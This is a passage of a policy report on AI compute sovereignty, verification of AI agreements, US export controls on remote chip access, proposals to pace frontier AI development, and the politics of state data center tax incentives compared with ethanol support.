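The EU's Cloud and AI Development Act sets four tiers of sovereignty, with stricter requirements for European ownership and location where the infrastructure is more sensitive, according to Tech Policy Press' *Which AI Sovereignty Are You Buying?*. American companies have responded by selling sovereignty as a product. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* surveyed products from Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon Web Services and OpenAI, and found that they can increase domestic control over computing and data but often rearrange a country's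 dependence on foreign suppliers.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker and colleagues describe six ways an outsider could verify what a cluster is doing. One uses security features built into the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programs. They say that much of the technology has yet to be built or stress-tested. Somebody would have to install the monitoring devices and check them for tampering, so a host could block those two approaches by refusing to admit inspectors.

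### Foreign operators

Governments can also claim authority over their own citizens and companies abroad, under the nationality principle. The United States and China have both passed laws that make their companies hand over data on request, wherever they store it. An American cloud company that runs a data center in Germany is therefore subject to two governments, which could give it conflicting orders.

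Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, tried to measure how common this is. They collected public information on 775 existing and planned data center projects outside the United States, worth $360 billion, and recorded who operates each one:

| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of investment in AI projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| US company | 18% | 48% | 56% |
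| Chinese company | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| Domestic company, outside the US and China | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| Other foreign company | 12% | about 0% | 0% |
| Not identified | 53% | 36% | 25% |

American companies operate relatively few of these projects, but theirs are the more expensive ones. The US share of investment is between 48 percent, if none of the unidentified operators are American, and 84 percent, if all of them are.

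The estimate is rough in other ways too. Richardson and colleagues used investment as a stand-in for computing capacity because few projects disclose their chips. They stopped collecting data in the third quarter of 2024, before much of the AI buildout. They also began by asking an AI search tool whether each country had any "sovereign compute projects", which may have turned up too many state-backed projects and too few commercial ones. The estimate probably understates China's share, since public information about its data centers is scarce.

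Still, the results are good evidence that building data centers at home doesn't free a country from foreign authority. They are weaker evidence of American control because, as Richardson and colleagues point out, a legal claim produces control only if the government can enforce it and the company cooperates.

### How easily the work can move

A host's leverage also depends on whether the company could do the same computing somewhere else. A model itself is easy to move. If it has a trillion parameters, the numbers that it learned in training, and each takes up two bytes, the whole model is 2,000 gigabytes. Qu and colleagues put the energy needed to transmit data at about 0.06 kilowatt-hours per gigabyte:

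2,000 × 0.06 = 120 kilowatt-hours

That is about what four American homes use in a day. The transfer would take 27 minutes over a fast connection of 10 gigabits a second.

The chips needed to run a frontier model are hard to find. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* stresses that computing can't move freely because it can only go where there is enough power, cooling and network capacity. By December 2025 the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, was running an estimated 100,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips, and nobody keeps a spare cluster of that size. A government that shut down such a site could delay a training run by months. The shutdown would have far less effect on a finished model that already serves customers from sites in several countries.

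Over a longer period, companies can choose where to build the next cluster. In Qu and colleagues' model, the best places for new data centers include the Arabian Peninsula, Canada and the Nordic countries. The model doesn't show where companies have actually moved, or whether the US government would let them take their chips there.

### Three sites compared

Two American campuses and one in the Gulf illustrate how the powers divide. American companies own the first two, a typical grid-connected campus in Virginia and a Texas campus with its own gas plant and no grid connection. The third is Stargate UAE, a large AI campus in Abu Dhabi that the Emirati company G42 is building and that OpenAI and Oracle are to operate.

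| | Virginia, on the grid | Texas, own gas plant | Stargate UAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can see its power use | The owner, the utility and, on request, state regulators | The owner, and the gas supplier indirectly | The operators and Emirati state-owned utilities |
| Who can enter | Local fire and building inspectors, environmental inspectors, police with a warrant | State environmental inspectors, fire officials, police with a warrant | Emirati authorities. US officials need permission |
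| Who can switch it off | The owner, or a court order. The utility can cut grid power but not backup generators | The owner, or a court order. The gas supplier can cut off fuel | The Emirati government and the operators |
| Who controls the chips | The owner and its tenants, under US law | The owner and its tenants, under US law | G42 and its American partners, under the terms of US export licenses |

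Electricity use gives a fair idea of how much computing a site can do. The Abilene site needed a little over 200 megawatts for its 100,000 chips, or about 2 kilowatts each, so a campus drawing 500 megawatts could be running about 250,000 similar chips. The meter doesn't show whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

In Virginia, a utility that cut off a data center's electricity would not immediately stop the computing, because the site's diesel generators would start within seconds and usually have fuel for a day or two. A government that wanted to stop the computing would do better to order the owner to shut it down. Officials' right to enter the site is also narrow. For example, a county fire inspector can examine the batteries but has no authority to ask which model the chips are training.

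The Texas campus has no utility meter, but a 500-megawatt gas plant burns roughly 100 million cubic feet of gas a day, and the supplier bills for it. The state's main means of control over such a campus is the air permit. When Texas froze environmental permits in September 2026, it stopped new on-site plants as well as data centers on the grid. Once a plant is running, the state would generally have to show that the owner had broken the permit's terms before using it against them, and those terms cover pollution rather than AI.

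Abu Dhabi has more direct control than any American regulator. The state owns the utilities, and G42's chairman is both the ruler's brother and the UAE's national security adviser. The UAE does not have similar control over the supply of chips.

### American conditions on chips for the Gulf

The US government has used chip exports to obtain promises from the UAE since before work on Stargate began. When Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in 2024, the two companies gave security assurances to both governments, and G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain, a Saudi company, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, provided they met security and reporting requirements.

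If G42 used its entire chip allowance at Stargate UAE, and each chip needed 2 kilowatts, the chips would use 70 megawatts, less than a tenth of the gigawatt or more planned for the site. American companies can obtain their own licenses for the site, but filling it will require many more approvals, and Washington can ask for something in return for each one. It can do so again when the chips need replacing.

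An export license gives the US government much less power over chips that have already arrived. The government can punish a breach by refusing further shipments or pursuing the companies involved, but it can't send inspectors into Abu Dhabi without the UAE's agreement. Iran has no legal authority over Stargate UAE, yet its military has publicly threatened the site, and Iranian strikes damaged other Gulf data centers in March 2026.

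### The rule on chips rented to Chinese companies

Until late 2026, US export controls largely covered transfers of chips rather than remote access to them. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, the government reminded exporters in May 2026 that since November 2023 a company headquartered in China has needed a license to obtain advanced American chips, even for a site in another country. But the same company could rent chips in someone else's data center in Malaysia, for example, because the chips stayed with their owner and only data crossed the border.

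The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on November 19, was meant to close this gap. The bureau is the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls. An exporter now needs a license to send advanced chips to a data center abroad if all of the following are true:

- The data center will provide computing to companies that have their headquarters, or an ultimate parent company, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.
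- The amount of computing exceeds a set threshold.
- The exporter knows this.

The threshold is a "total processing performance" of 12 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A chip's score is, in simplified form, the number of trillions of operations it can perform each second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, an older AI chip, performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers:

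990 × 16 = 15,840

12,000,000 / 15,840 ≈ 758 chips

With cooling and other equipment, 758 H100 chips need about 1 megawatt. A 100-megawatt data center full of H100s would therefore cross the threshold if it rented 1 percent of its capacity to Chinese companies.

The duty also continues after the sale. If a data center bought its chips to serve local banks and later rents them to a Chinese AI company, it then needs a license, even if it had no part in the original export. Data centers that were already serving such customers have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain one or "face future export restrictions". Computing for the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies is exempt. Morrison Foerster thinks some of the rule's statements about the legality of earlier arrangements are open to challenge.

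Since the license depends on who the customer is, the host country's laws can't remove the requirement. A Chinese company could still evade it by hiding behind a front company or by renting slightly less than the threshold in each of several data centers. The rule counts data centers together if they are linked to work as one system, so splitting the compute would be of little use for training a frontier model, though it might suit a company that only wants to run models for its users.

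Enforcement still depends partly on the host government. American officials have limited means of checking a Malaysian operator's customer list without Malaysia's help. The rule therefore exposes governments that tolerate evasion to import restrictions, new license requirements and a worse status under US export controls.

The bureau also requires licenses for sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk that chips will be diverted to unauthorized users. Companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the exporter reports the transaction. This gives an American cloud company in Malaysia an advantage over a Malaysian one. The exemption has a security rationale, because Washington can give orders to American companies, but it also benefits those companies commercially.

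The rule formally ended most of the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licenses for chips almost everywhere. In May 2025, amid protests from the industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, which had never been enforced. The protests are evidence that the industry pressed for looser controls, but the allies' objections make it hard to say whose pressure mattered. The new rule didn't come from the usual process. According to the bureau's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), it was written by and at the direction of the Treasury and the National Security Council.

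Similar conditions apply even to chips in China. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, a January 2026 rule requires companies that apply to sell certain chips there to list remote users in China and seven other places, and requires the buyer to screen its customers. China can inspect a data center in Shanghai far more easily than the United States can check that the buyer screened its customers.

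### What proposals to slow AI down would need

*Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter published in July 2026 and signed by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of AI development. It doesn't specify the tools or call for access to data centers.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has been more specific. In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed that outside evaluators work inside each frontier company with access like an employee's. Amodei calls this the key step for verifying any promise about pacing and compares it to bank supervision, in which officials sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law built on five principles, with evaluators as one of them. Stanton (2026),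 in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, gives the details. Nearly all of them depend on access to the developer:

| Proposal | What a regulator would need | Does it need access to the data center? |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessments and reports of serious incidents | The developer's records | No |
| Mandatory testing, with power to block a release or a training run | The model, and authority over the developer | Only if the developer disobeys |
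| Embedded evaluators | The developer's staff and internal systems | Usually not |
| A waiting period before a much stronger model helps build the next one | Records of how the developer uses its models | Helpful as a check |
| A limit on how fast capabilities advance across the industry | Comparable results from every developer | Helpful as a check |
| Blocking China's remote access to data centers | The operator's customer records | Sometimes |

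The last two columns are inferred from the proposals, since Amodei doesn't describe enforcement in this detail. If these inferences are right, a government that wants to regulate an American developer needs authority over the company more than over its data centers. Even if the chips were in Abu Dhabi, a law of this kind would bind Anthropic or OpenAI, and an evaluator in San Francisco could ask to see the records of a training run.

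Location matters more when the developer is foreign. The United States can't place evaluators in a Chinese company by passing a law, and Amodei acknowledges that it would be hard to verify authoritarian governments' compliance. An international agreement would need inspectors, monitoring devices or special chips at the sites, and each country would have to consent to them. Until such an agreement exists, Amodei relies on denying access to chips. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists three chip-control bills that he supports. The original version of one, the Chip Security Act, would require exported chips to include a way to verify their location.

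Amodei runs Anthropic, which these rules would regulate, and he notes that people have accused it of regulatory capture. The suspicion is reasonable, because testing and evaluators would cost a small competitor proportionally more than Anthropic. But companies can ask for regulation that also serves the public, and under Carpenter and Moss's test a proposal can't be capture before it changes policy. Amodei also wants states to remain free to go further than a federal law, which a company seeking the lightest possible rules would be unlikely to want.

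Anthropic has already let in embedded evaluators, and a White House accord called for similar steps across the industry. These steps seem unlikely to become law. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto anything they passed.

### Whether energy politics could weaken oversight

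A government can have the legal power to regulate AI and still be reluctant to use it. Energy politics could increase that reluctance in at least four ways. Each starts from something that has already happened, but the effect on AI oversight is so far an inference:

| Source of pressure | Observed | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Tax revenue | Loudoun County, Virginia, gets 31 percent of its revenue from data centers | Officials would resist AI rules that might drive data centers away |
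| Competition between states | States have answered each other's tax exemptions with their own | States would also compete by weakening AI laws |
| Confidential contracts | Louisiana's utility commission let Meta withhold the records behind its demand forecast | AI regulators would lack the same information |
| Utilities with plants to pay off | Entergy is building gas plants for Meta that could outlast Meta's contract | Utilities would oppose orders that might close the data center |

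Loudoun County, Virginia, depends heavily on tax revenue from data centers, but a county has no authority over AI models, so its dependence matters only if it influences the state or Congress. A possible example is Governor Glenn Youngkin's veto in March 2025 of a bill to regulate AI systems that make important decisions about people. He said the bill would harm job creation and business investment. However, it covered uses such as hiring and lending rather than the training of frontier models, and a pro-business governor might have vetoed it even in a state with no data centers.

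California and New York both passed laws on frontier AI in 2025. Most of the leading American developers are based in California, and their importance to its economy may have softened its law but didn't prevent it. Neither state depends on data centers as much as northern Virginia does, so the contrast with Virginia is consistent with the idea that tax revenue from data centers discourages regulation. But three states are too few to establish this, and they differ in many other ways.

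A state's tax exemption applies only to what a company builds there, but its AI law can apply to any developer that offers a model to its residents, wherever the chips are. OpenAI would gain nothing under such a law by moving a cluster from Virginia to Ohio. Companies therefore have less reason to choose a state for lenient AI laws than for cheap power, although legislators might not realize this.

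A company's threat to leave can work even if leaving would make little sense. Technology companies have repeatedly told utility regulators that high rates could send them elsewhere, and some have made similar warnings about AI laws. In 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might stop operating in the European Union if it could not comply with the EU's AI Act, then said days later that it had no plans to leave. In 2024 OpenAI argued that a California safety bill could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, saying mainly that it singled out the largest models regardless of how people used them, and signed a narrower one the next year. The warnings about AI laws concerned customers and staff, and no company appears to have publicly threatened to cancel a data center over an AI safety law.

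Confidential contracts that keep power demand secret could hide how much computing a developer has, which helps show whether it can train a much larger model. But the utility always knows the demand, and a legislature can give a regulator the right to ask for it. The secrecy is a greater obstacle for the public, researchers and other governments. The registry of large loads that FERC allowed PJM to keep could help federal officials, though it was designed to protect the grid and would not show what any data center was computing.

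A utility that has built power plants for one customer wants that customer to stay, and so do the households that might otherwise have to pay for the plants. Both would have a strong reason to oppose closing the data center. They have much less reason to oppose Amodei's proposals, which mostly restrict what a company does with its chips. Anthropic now waits 14 days before using a newly trained model for research on improving future models. During that time, the chips can serve customers or run other experiments, so the utility sells about as much electricity as before.

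A temporary shutdown would hurt the developer more than the utility. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a new 100-megawatt AI data center earns nearly $200 million a month at full capacity, so a three-month shutdown order would cost the developer almost $600 million in revenue. A minimum bill could protect the utility and its other customers for most of that time. If energy dependence weakens AI oversight, it is therefore more likely to do so by making permanent shutdown politically difficult than by preventing tests or inspections.

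In the UAE, the government is even less likely to act against the industry because it is also an investor. If American developers relied on Gulf sites for much of their computing, the US government might also hesitate to enforce its license conditions, because cutting off the next chip shipment would hurt OpenAI as well as G42.

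## Whether support for a buildout can be withdrawn

Tax breaks and mandates create groups that defend them, just as a power plant built for one data center gives the utility a reason to keep that customer. E. E. Schattschneider, a political scientist who studied tariffs, wrote in 1935 that "new policies create a new politics." Paul Pierson developed this idea into a theory of policy feedback in *When Effect Becomes Cause* (1993).

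### How a policy gains defenders

Feedback typically builds up in stages:

1. A government makes an activity more profitable, and companies build on the assumption that the policy will last.
2. Owners, lenders and workers now stand to lose if it ends.
3. Counties begin to budget for the taxes that the new sites pay.
4. These groups organize and spend part of their gains on defending the policy.
5. Legislators find that repeal would hurt people they can name, in return for savings that few voters would notice.

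The policy is locked in when it continues even though the same legislature would not adopt it today. None of these stages requires that anyone lobbied for the policy at the start, so feedback is compatible with Breetz's view that politicians often act first.

Defenders of data center tax breaks came forward quickly in 2026. After Illinois Governor JB Pritzker paused the state's incentives, Climate Jobs Illinois, which represents 15 unions, urged him to reverse the decision and warned that jobs would go to neighboring states (Insurance Journal, 2026). The Virginia Chamber of Commerce (2026) wrote to legislators that cutting Virginia's exemption would send an "exceptionally negative message" to companies in other industries too. In Texas, the law firm Holland & Knight founded a new trade group, the Texas Data Center Association. Three days after a hearing on repeal, two of the firm's lawyers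 published *Texas Data Center Tax Exemption Faces Serious Legislative Risk* (Warner and Thornton, 2026), which invited companies to join the group.

### When feedback turns against a policy

A policy can also create its own opponents. Alan Jacobs and Kent Weaver argue in *When Policies Undo Themselves* (2015) that this happens when a policy causes losses nobody expected, especially to groups that can organize, and when politicians have an alternative to offer. R. Douglas Arnold's *The Logic of Congressional Action* (1990) argues that voters punish politicians for a loss only if they can trace it to something the politicians did.

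A sales tax exemption costs a state more as companies buy more servers, and in Texas and Ohio the cost rose far faster than officials had forecast. When Texas adopted its exemption in 2013 and expanded it in 2015, analysts expected "no significant fiscal impact," according to Warner and Thornton. It cost the state $5.4 million in 2015. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that by 2025 the state was forecasting a loss of $3.2 billion over two years, roughly 300 times as much per year, and that officials now call that an underestimate. Ohio expected to lose $136 million in 2025 but lost $1.6 billion, according to Signal Cleveland.

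The corn ethanol mandate has a built-in limit of 15 billion gallons a year, so its success could not surprise legislators in the same way. Its costs did jump when the country reached the blend wall, but the increase appeared in the price of RINs, which few voters have heard of.

### The ethanol tax credit and the mandate

Until the end of 2011, the federal government supported corn ethanol with both a tax credit and a mandate. The credit paid companies 45 cents for each gallon of ethanol they blended into gasoline. Congress let the credit expire but kept the mandate.

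| | Blenders' tax credit | Renewable Fuel Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Cost in the federal budget | Nearly $6 billion a year | Almost none |
| Who bore the cost | Taxpayers | Refiners at first, then mostly buyers of fuel |
| End date | December 31, 2011 | None |
| What Congress had to do to end it | Nothing | Pass a new law |

The credit's cost was easy to see. In March 2011 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, listed it as a duplicate of the mandate. That June the Senate voted 73 to 27 for an amendment to end it immediately, but the bill carrying the amendment never became law. The credit ended later because its supporters could not get another extension.

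The industry did not fight as hard for the credit as it might have. Growth Energy had proposed in 2010 to phase it out and spend some of the money on fuel pumps and cars that could use more ethanol. Producers could do without the credit because the mandate still guaranteed them a market. Low RIN prices in 2012 also suggest that refiners would have blended most of the ethanol without either policy.

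The mandate survived the collapse in fuel use during the pandemic. EPA responded by cutting the conventional volume for 2020 to 12.5 billion gallons, but by 2022 it was back at 15 billion, according to Gerveni and colleagues.

The two policies differed in several ways, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the end date. The federal biodiesel credit is a useful check because it was also visible in the budget and had an end date. Congress let it lapse six times between 2009 and 2017, but restored it each time with payments for the gap. Biodiesel cost much more than diesel, so its producers needed the credit more than ethanol producers needed theirs. An end date makes it easier to withdraw support, but a determined industry can still get an extension.

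### What the states withdrew in 2026

At least 28 of the 38 states that offer data center incentives considered ending or reducing them in 2026, according to a summary in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Data Centers Used To Be A Prize. States Are Having Second Thoughts*, but far fewer did so.

Virginia came closest to a large repeal. The state Senate wanted to end the sales tax exemption for data centers, now worth nearly $2 billion a year. Governor Abigail Spanberger and House Democrats objected that this would amount to breaking a contract (Aton, 2026, *Virginia Dems clinch deal to tax data centers*). The dispute nearly shut down the state government. In June the two chambers agreed to keep the exemption and tax the power data centers use.

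The Virginia General Assembly's *Data Center Electricity Consumption Tax* (2026) sets the rate at 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour from July 2026 to July 2028, including for power that companies generate themselves. A 500-megawatt site at full load would owe about $48 million a year. But the state can keep only $600 million a year and must refund the rest to the companies in proportion to what they paid. Data centers would reach that limit at:

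$600 million / $0.011 = 54.5 billion kilowatt-hours

That is a constant load of about 6.2 gigawatts. Growth beyond it brings the state no more revenue from the tax and lowers the average rate companies pay. At the limit, the state recovers about 30 percent of what the exemption costs.

Arizona will accept no new applications for its data center tax exemption from July 2026 through June 2029. Governor Katie Hobbs had wanted to repeal it, according to Axios' *Bipartisan budget includes Trump tax cuts and data center subsidy moratorium* (2026). The Arizona Joint Legislative Budget Committee's *House and Senate Budget Bills As Engrossed* estimates savings of $12 million in the first year, $19 million in the second and $26 million in the third. Companies already in the program keep their tax breaks (Kirwan, 2026), which can last up to ten years (KPMG, 2026).

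North Carolina repealed its tax exemption for the electricity that data centers buy, starting in August 2026, but kept the exemptions for equipment and supporting infrastructure (EY, 2026). Skibell (2026), in *North Carolina budget deal would trim but not eliminate data center tax*, puts the state's saving from the repeal at about $20 million a year. Governor Josh Stein, who had asked for a complete phase-out by 2032, has said the breaks cost up to $57 million a year, E&E News reported. By these figures, the legislature withdrew roughly a third of the support.

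**Washington** has gone further, ending its exemption for replacement servers in 2026, a change the governor's office expects to raise $60 million a year. Governor Bob Ferguson now proposes to end the last exemption for new data centers, worth more than $25 million a year, according to *Data Centers To Lose Out on Tax Breaks* (Robinson, 2026). The legislature has not yet voted on the proposal.

Ohio and Texas have the most money at stake, and neither has settled whether to withdraw its support. Ohio's legislature tried to end the state's sales-tax exemption for data centers in 2025, but Governor Mike DeWine vetoed the repeal. In 2026 DeWine paused new requests while a legislative committee studied the industry, according to News 5 Cleveland's *DeWine halts new sales-tax breaks for data centers*. The pause does not affect earlier agreements, and some of the largest let a company claim the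 exemption at any data center it builds in the state. A bill to regulate data centers then stalled in June because House members objected to extending the tax break. One senator said that multi-decade commitments limited what the legislature could do, according to WYSU's *Tax break debate stalls new Ohio data center laws. What now?* (2026).

In Texas, Senator Joan Huffman, who chairs the Senate Finance Committee and voted for the exemption in 2013, has promised a bill to reform or repeal it in the session that starts in January 2027. The Data Center Coalition told the committee that repeal would endanger the state's rise as a data center market. It cited a PwC study it had commissioned, which found that data centers added $65.8 billion to the Texas economy in 2024. That total does not show how much of the activity Texas would have had without the tax break.

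| State | Data centers that already had the break | New data centers |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia | Keep it, but pay a power tax until July 2028 | The same |
| Arizona | Keep it | Can't apply until July 2029 |
| North Carolina | Lose the part for electricity | The same |
| Washington | Lose the part for replacement servers | Would lose the rest under the governor's proposal |
| Ohio | Keep it | Can't request a new agreement for now |
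| Texas | Keep it, for now | Can still apply |

### Weaker lock-in or an early stage

Politicians in both parties turned against data center tax breaks within a few years of the AI boom, whereas ethanol kept some form of federal tax break for 33 years after its first exemption in 1978. Data center tax breaks look much less secure. State legislators have to balance a budget, and a sum like Ohio's $1.6 billion could pay for something else. Data centers also employ few people once construction ends, while ethanol supports corn prices across whole states. The November ballot measures showed that voters are hostile to data centers, which makes it safer for politicians to oppose them.

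Yet most of the financial support continues. Virginia's tax and Arizona's freeze both end on fixed dates, and the industry's position will then improve unless legislators act again. South Dakota, Colorado and New Hampshire have created new incentives, though with restrictions, according to Bloomberg Tax's *States Target Data Center Tax Breaks With Rollbacks, Guardrails* (2026). A 2025 federal law also lets companies deduct the full cost of servers in the first year. Since that rule covers equipment in most industries, data center companies would have many allies if Congress tried to end it.

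States are cautious partly because the US Constitution restricts their power to impair contracts. A signed agreement therefore protects a company better than an ordinary tax exemption, which a legislature can usually repeal. Virginia's power tax recovers some of the money while leaving the agreements in place. Texas senators have discussed whether to honor exemptions they have already granted. Refusing to do so would be a far clearer break with past practice than anything another state did in 2026.

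Freezing only new applications is easier than repealing support for existing recipients because the companies that lose may not have chosen a site yet. A freeze also gives existing data centers a cost advantage over new competitors, so their operators may accept it. The 2026 measures therefore may not prove that lock-in is weak. Repeal for existing recipients in Texas or Virginia would be much better evidence of that.

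The state exemptions resemble the ethanol tax credit because both cost a treasury a sum that auditors can publish. The power plants and lines built for data centers are more like the ethanol mandate, since people pay for them through prices and no legislature has to renew the arrangement.

### What customers owe if a data center leaves

Chips usually stay in service for three to six years, so a company can reconsider a site each time it replaces them. A gas plant can run for 30 years or more, and a transmission line for longer. An asset is stranded when it can no longer earn enough to cover what its owners spent on it.

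Suppose a utility builds a $1 billion gas plant for a data center and recovers the money evenly over 30 years, with a 7 percent return on the part not yet recovered. The data center pays for everything until it leaves after ten years. The utility still has to recover two-thirds of its investment:

$1 billion × 20/30 = $667 million

In the following year, other customers owe $33 million of depreciation and a return of $47 million, or $80 million in all. If households pay half of that and there are a million of them, each pays $40. The charge then falls every year. A contract with a longer minimum term reduces the total, provided that the company actually pays for the years it has left:

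| Minimum term the data center pays for | Investment left for other customers | Total they pay, including the return |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | $667 million | $1,157 million |
| 15 years | $500 million | $780 million |
| 20 years | $333 million | $462 million |

These totals leave out fuel and repairs, and assume that the plant's power is worth nothing to anyone else. At present it would be worth a lot. Entergy plans to buy Cottonwood, a gas plant more than 20 years old, for about $1.8 billion. That is roughly $1,400 per kilowatt, about the same as the original budget for the first three plants for Meta. As long as power is this scarce, a utility that loses one data center can use or sell the electricity.

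If demand for AI computing fell sharply, or new chips needed much less power, many data centers might leave together. Utilities would then have spare plants at the same time and few buyers for them, so customers' losses would be largest when the plants would sell for little.

South Carolina shows how little a legislature can undo once the money has been spent. A 2007 state law let utilities charge customers for nuclear plants during construction. In 2017, two utilities abandoned a pair of unfinished reactors after spending about $9 billion. Legislators repealed the law the next year, but customers of the larger utility still had to pay about $2.3 billion more for the reactors over 20 years.

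Ethanol investors had no such protection. When VeraSun, one of the largest US ethanol producers, went bankrupt in 2008, its shareholders and lenders took the losses. Distillery owners have a strong reason to defend a policy because they bear the risk that it will end. A utility that can recover its costs from other customers risks less if a data center leaves, so it has less reason to refuse a risky project.

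### Safeguards and their records

End dates force supporters to win a new vote, but they can make investment erratic. The federal tax credit for wind power was due to expire at the end of 2012, and developers rushed to finish projects before then. They installed about 13 gigawatts that year and only 1 gigawatt in 2013, even though Congress had renewed the credit in January. A gradual phase-out would avoid some of this disruption, but the government would have to pay for longer.

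Disclosure takes little effort, and it seems to have worked in Ohio and Texas, where published cost figures preceded the pause and the hearing. Without comparing their forecasts with the revenue they lost, the two states would have had little to debate. Ferguson's proposal in Washington would also ban public agencies from signing nondisclosure agreements about data centers and make operators publish their water and energy use. But publishing the cost helps only if someone is prepared to act on it. Georgia estimates that its exemptions cost state and local governments $2.5 billion in 2026, and Robinson still ranks its tax breaks among the country's largest.

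Consumer advocates can act on such information in a rate case. In a state with 3 million households, a $3 million annual budget for experts and lawyers would cost each household a dollar a year. The advocates' effect is hard to measure, because nobody knows what a commission would have decided without them. The Cottonwood settlement gives some idea of the possible return. Meta's side agreed to absorb $331 million, and although testimony by the commission staff's consultant was probably only one of the reasons, an expert costs a tiny fraction of that sum. An advocate whose budget depends on the legislature can lose that funding after offending a powerful utility.

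Most minimum contract terms are so new that no utility has had to enforce them against a large company in financial trouble. After Ohio regulators approved strict terms in 2025 for data centers served by AEP, requests for power fell from about 30 gigawatts to 13. This suggests that the terms discouraged speculative requests, though they may have driven away some serious developers too.

A clawback makes a company repay a tax break if it fails to keep its promises. By July 2026, Texas had audited 20 of the 138 data centers in its tax-exemption program and found six in breach. At least four had created too few jobs. All six must repay the tax, according to The Texas Tribune. These results show that the audits are worth doing. But they came late, because companies can claim the exemption from the start and have five years to meet their targets. The other 118 sites may have a better or worse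 record.

A clawback also can't make up for a modest promise. The smaller Texas sites have to invest $200 million and create 20 jobs. If a company spent all of that money on taxable equipment, the state would waive $12.5 million at its 6.25 percent rate, or $625,000 per job, even if the company kept its promises. The exemption also covers electricity, so the cost per job would be higher.

### Federal backing for AI infrastructure

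In November 2025 OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, suggested a government guarantee "that allows the financing to happen." After heavy criticism, Friar said she had meant that government and industry should both play their part, according to Brookings' *OpenAI floats federal support for AI infrastructure* (2025). Sam Altman then said that OpenAI did not want guarantees for its data centers. But the month before, the company had asked the White House to extend a tax credit for chip factories to AI servers, data centers and grid equipment.

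A loan guarantee is a promise to repay lenders if the borrower can't. Suppose a company borrows $10 billion to build data centers, and a guarantee cuts its interest rate from 8 to 5 percent. The company saves $300 million a year. If there is a 10 percent chance that it defaults, and lenders would then recover half their money, the government's expected loss is:

0.10 × 0.50 × $10 billion = $500 million

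Under federal budget rules, the government records the estimated cost of a guarantee when it makes the promise. The actual cost will be either nothing or $5 billion, so an optimistic estimate can make a guarantee look cheap for years.

A guarantee would also give the government a reason to help the company, since the government would lose money if the company failed. The AI Now Institute argues that AI companies want to become too big to fail, and that public investment would commit the country to their continued dominance. That prediction is more plausible for companies that rely on borrowed money than for Alphabet or Microsoft, which can pay for much of their construction out of profits. The government has already taken on some risk indirectly. In November 2025 the Energy Department lent Constellation $1 billion to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Microsoft has agreed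 to buy the reactor's power for 20 years.

Brookings compares federal support for AI with support for the railroads. Starting in 1862, Congress gave railroad companies land along their routes and 30-year loans, and in return the government got low rates for its own freight and passengers. Farmers in towns with only one railroad had no such protection. Some paid up to twice as much per unit of weight to ship a short distance as others paid to ship farther where railroads competed. Congress did not ban unreasonable discrimination until 1887, when it created the Interstate Commerce Commission. Brookings concludes that any public money for AI infrastructure should come with a duty to offer access on fair and equal terms.

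An access rule would help smaller AI companies, but it would do nothing for ratepayers unless the government also required data centers to cover their power costs. It would also reduce a company's expected profit, so the company might want more support in exchange. Someone would also have to enforce the rule, and the enforcer may come to side with the industry, as Richard Olney expected the Interstate Commerce Commission to do with the railroads.

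Whether conditions last also depends on their timing and legal form. President Trump revoked President Biden's conditions for federal sites before any data center had opened under them. A president can't rewrite a signed loan agreement as easily. Contracts have made it hard for Virginia and Ohio to withdraw their promises to data center companies, and could make it equally hard for a company to escape its commitments to the public.
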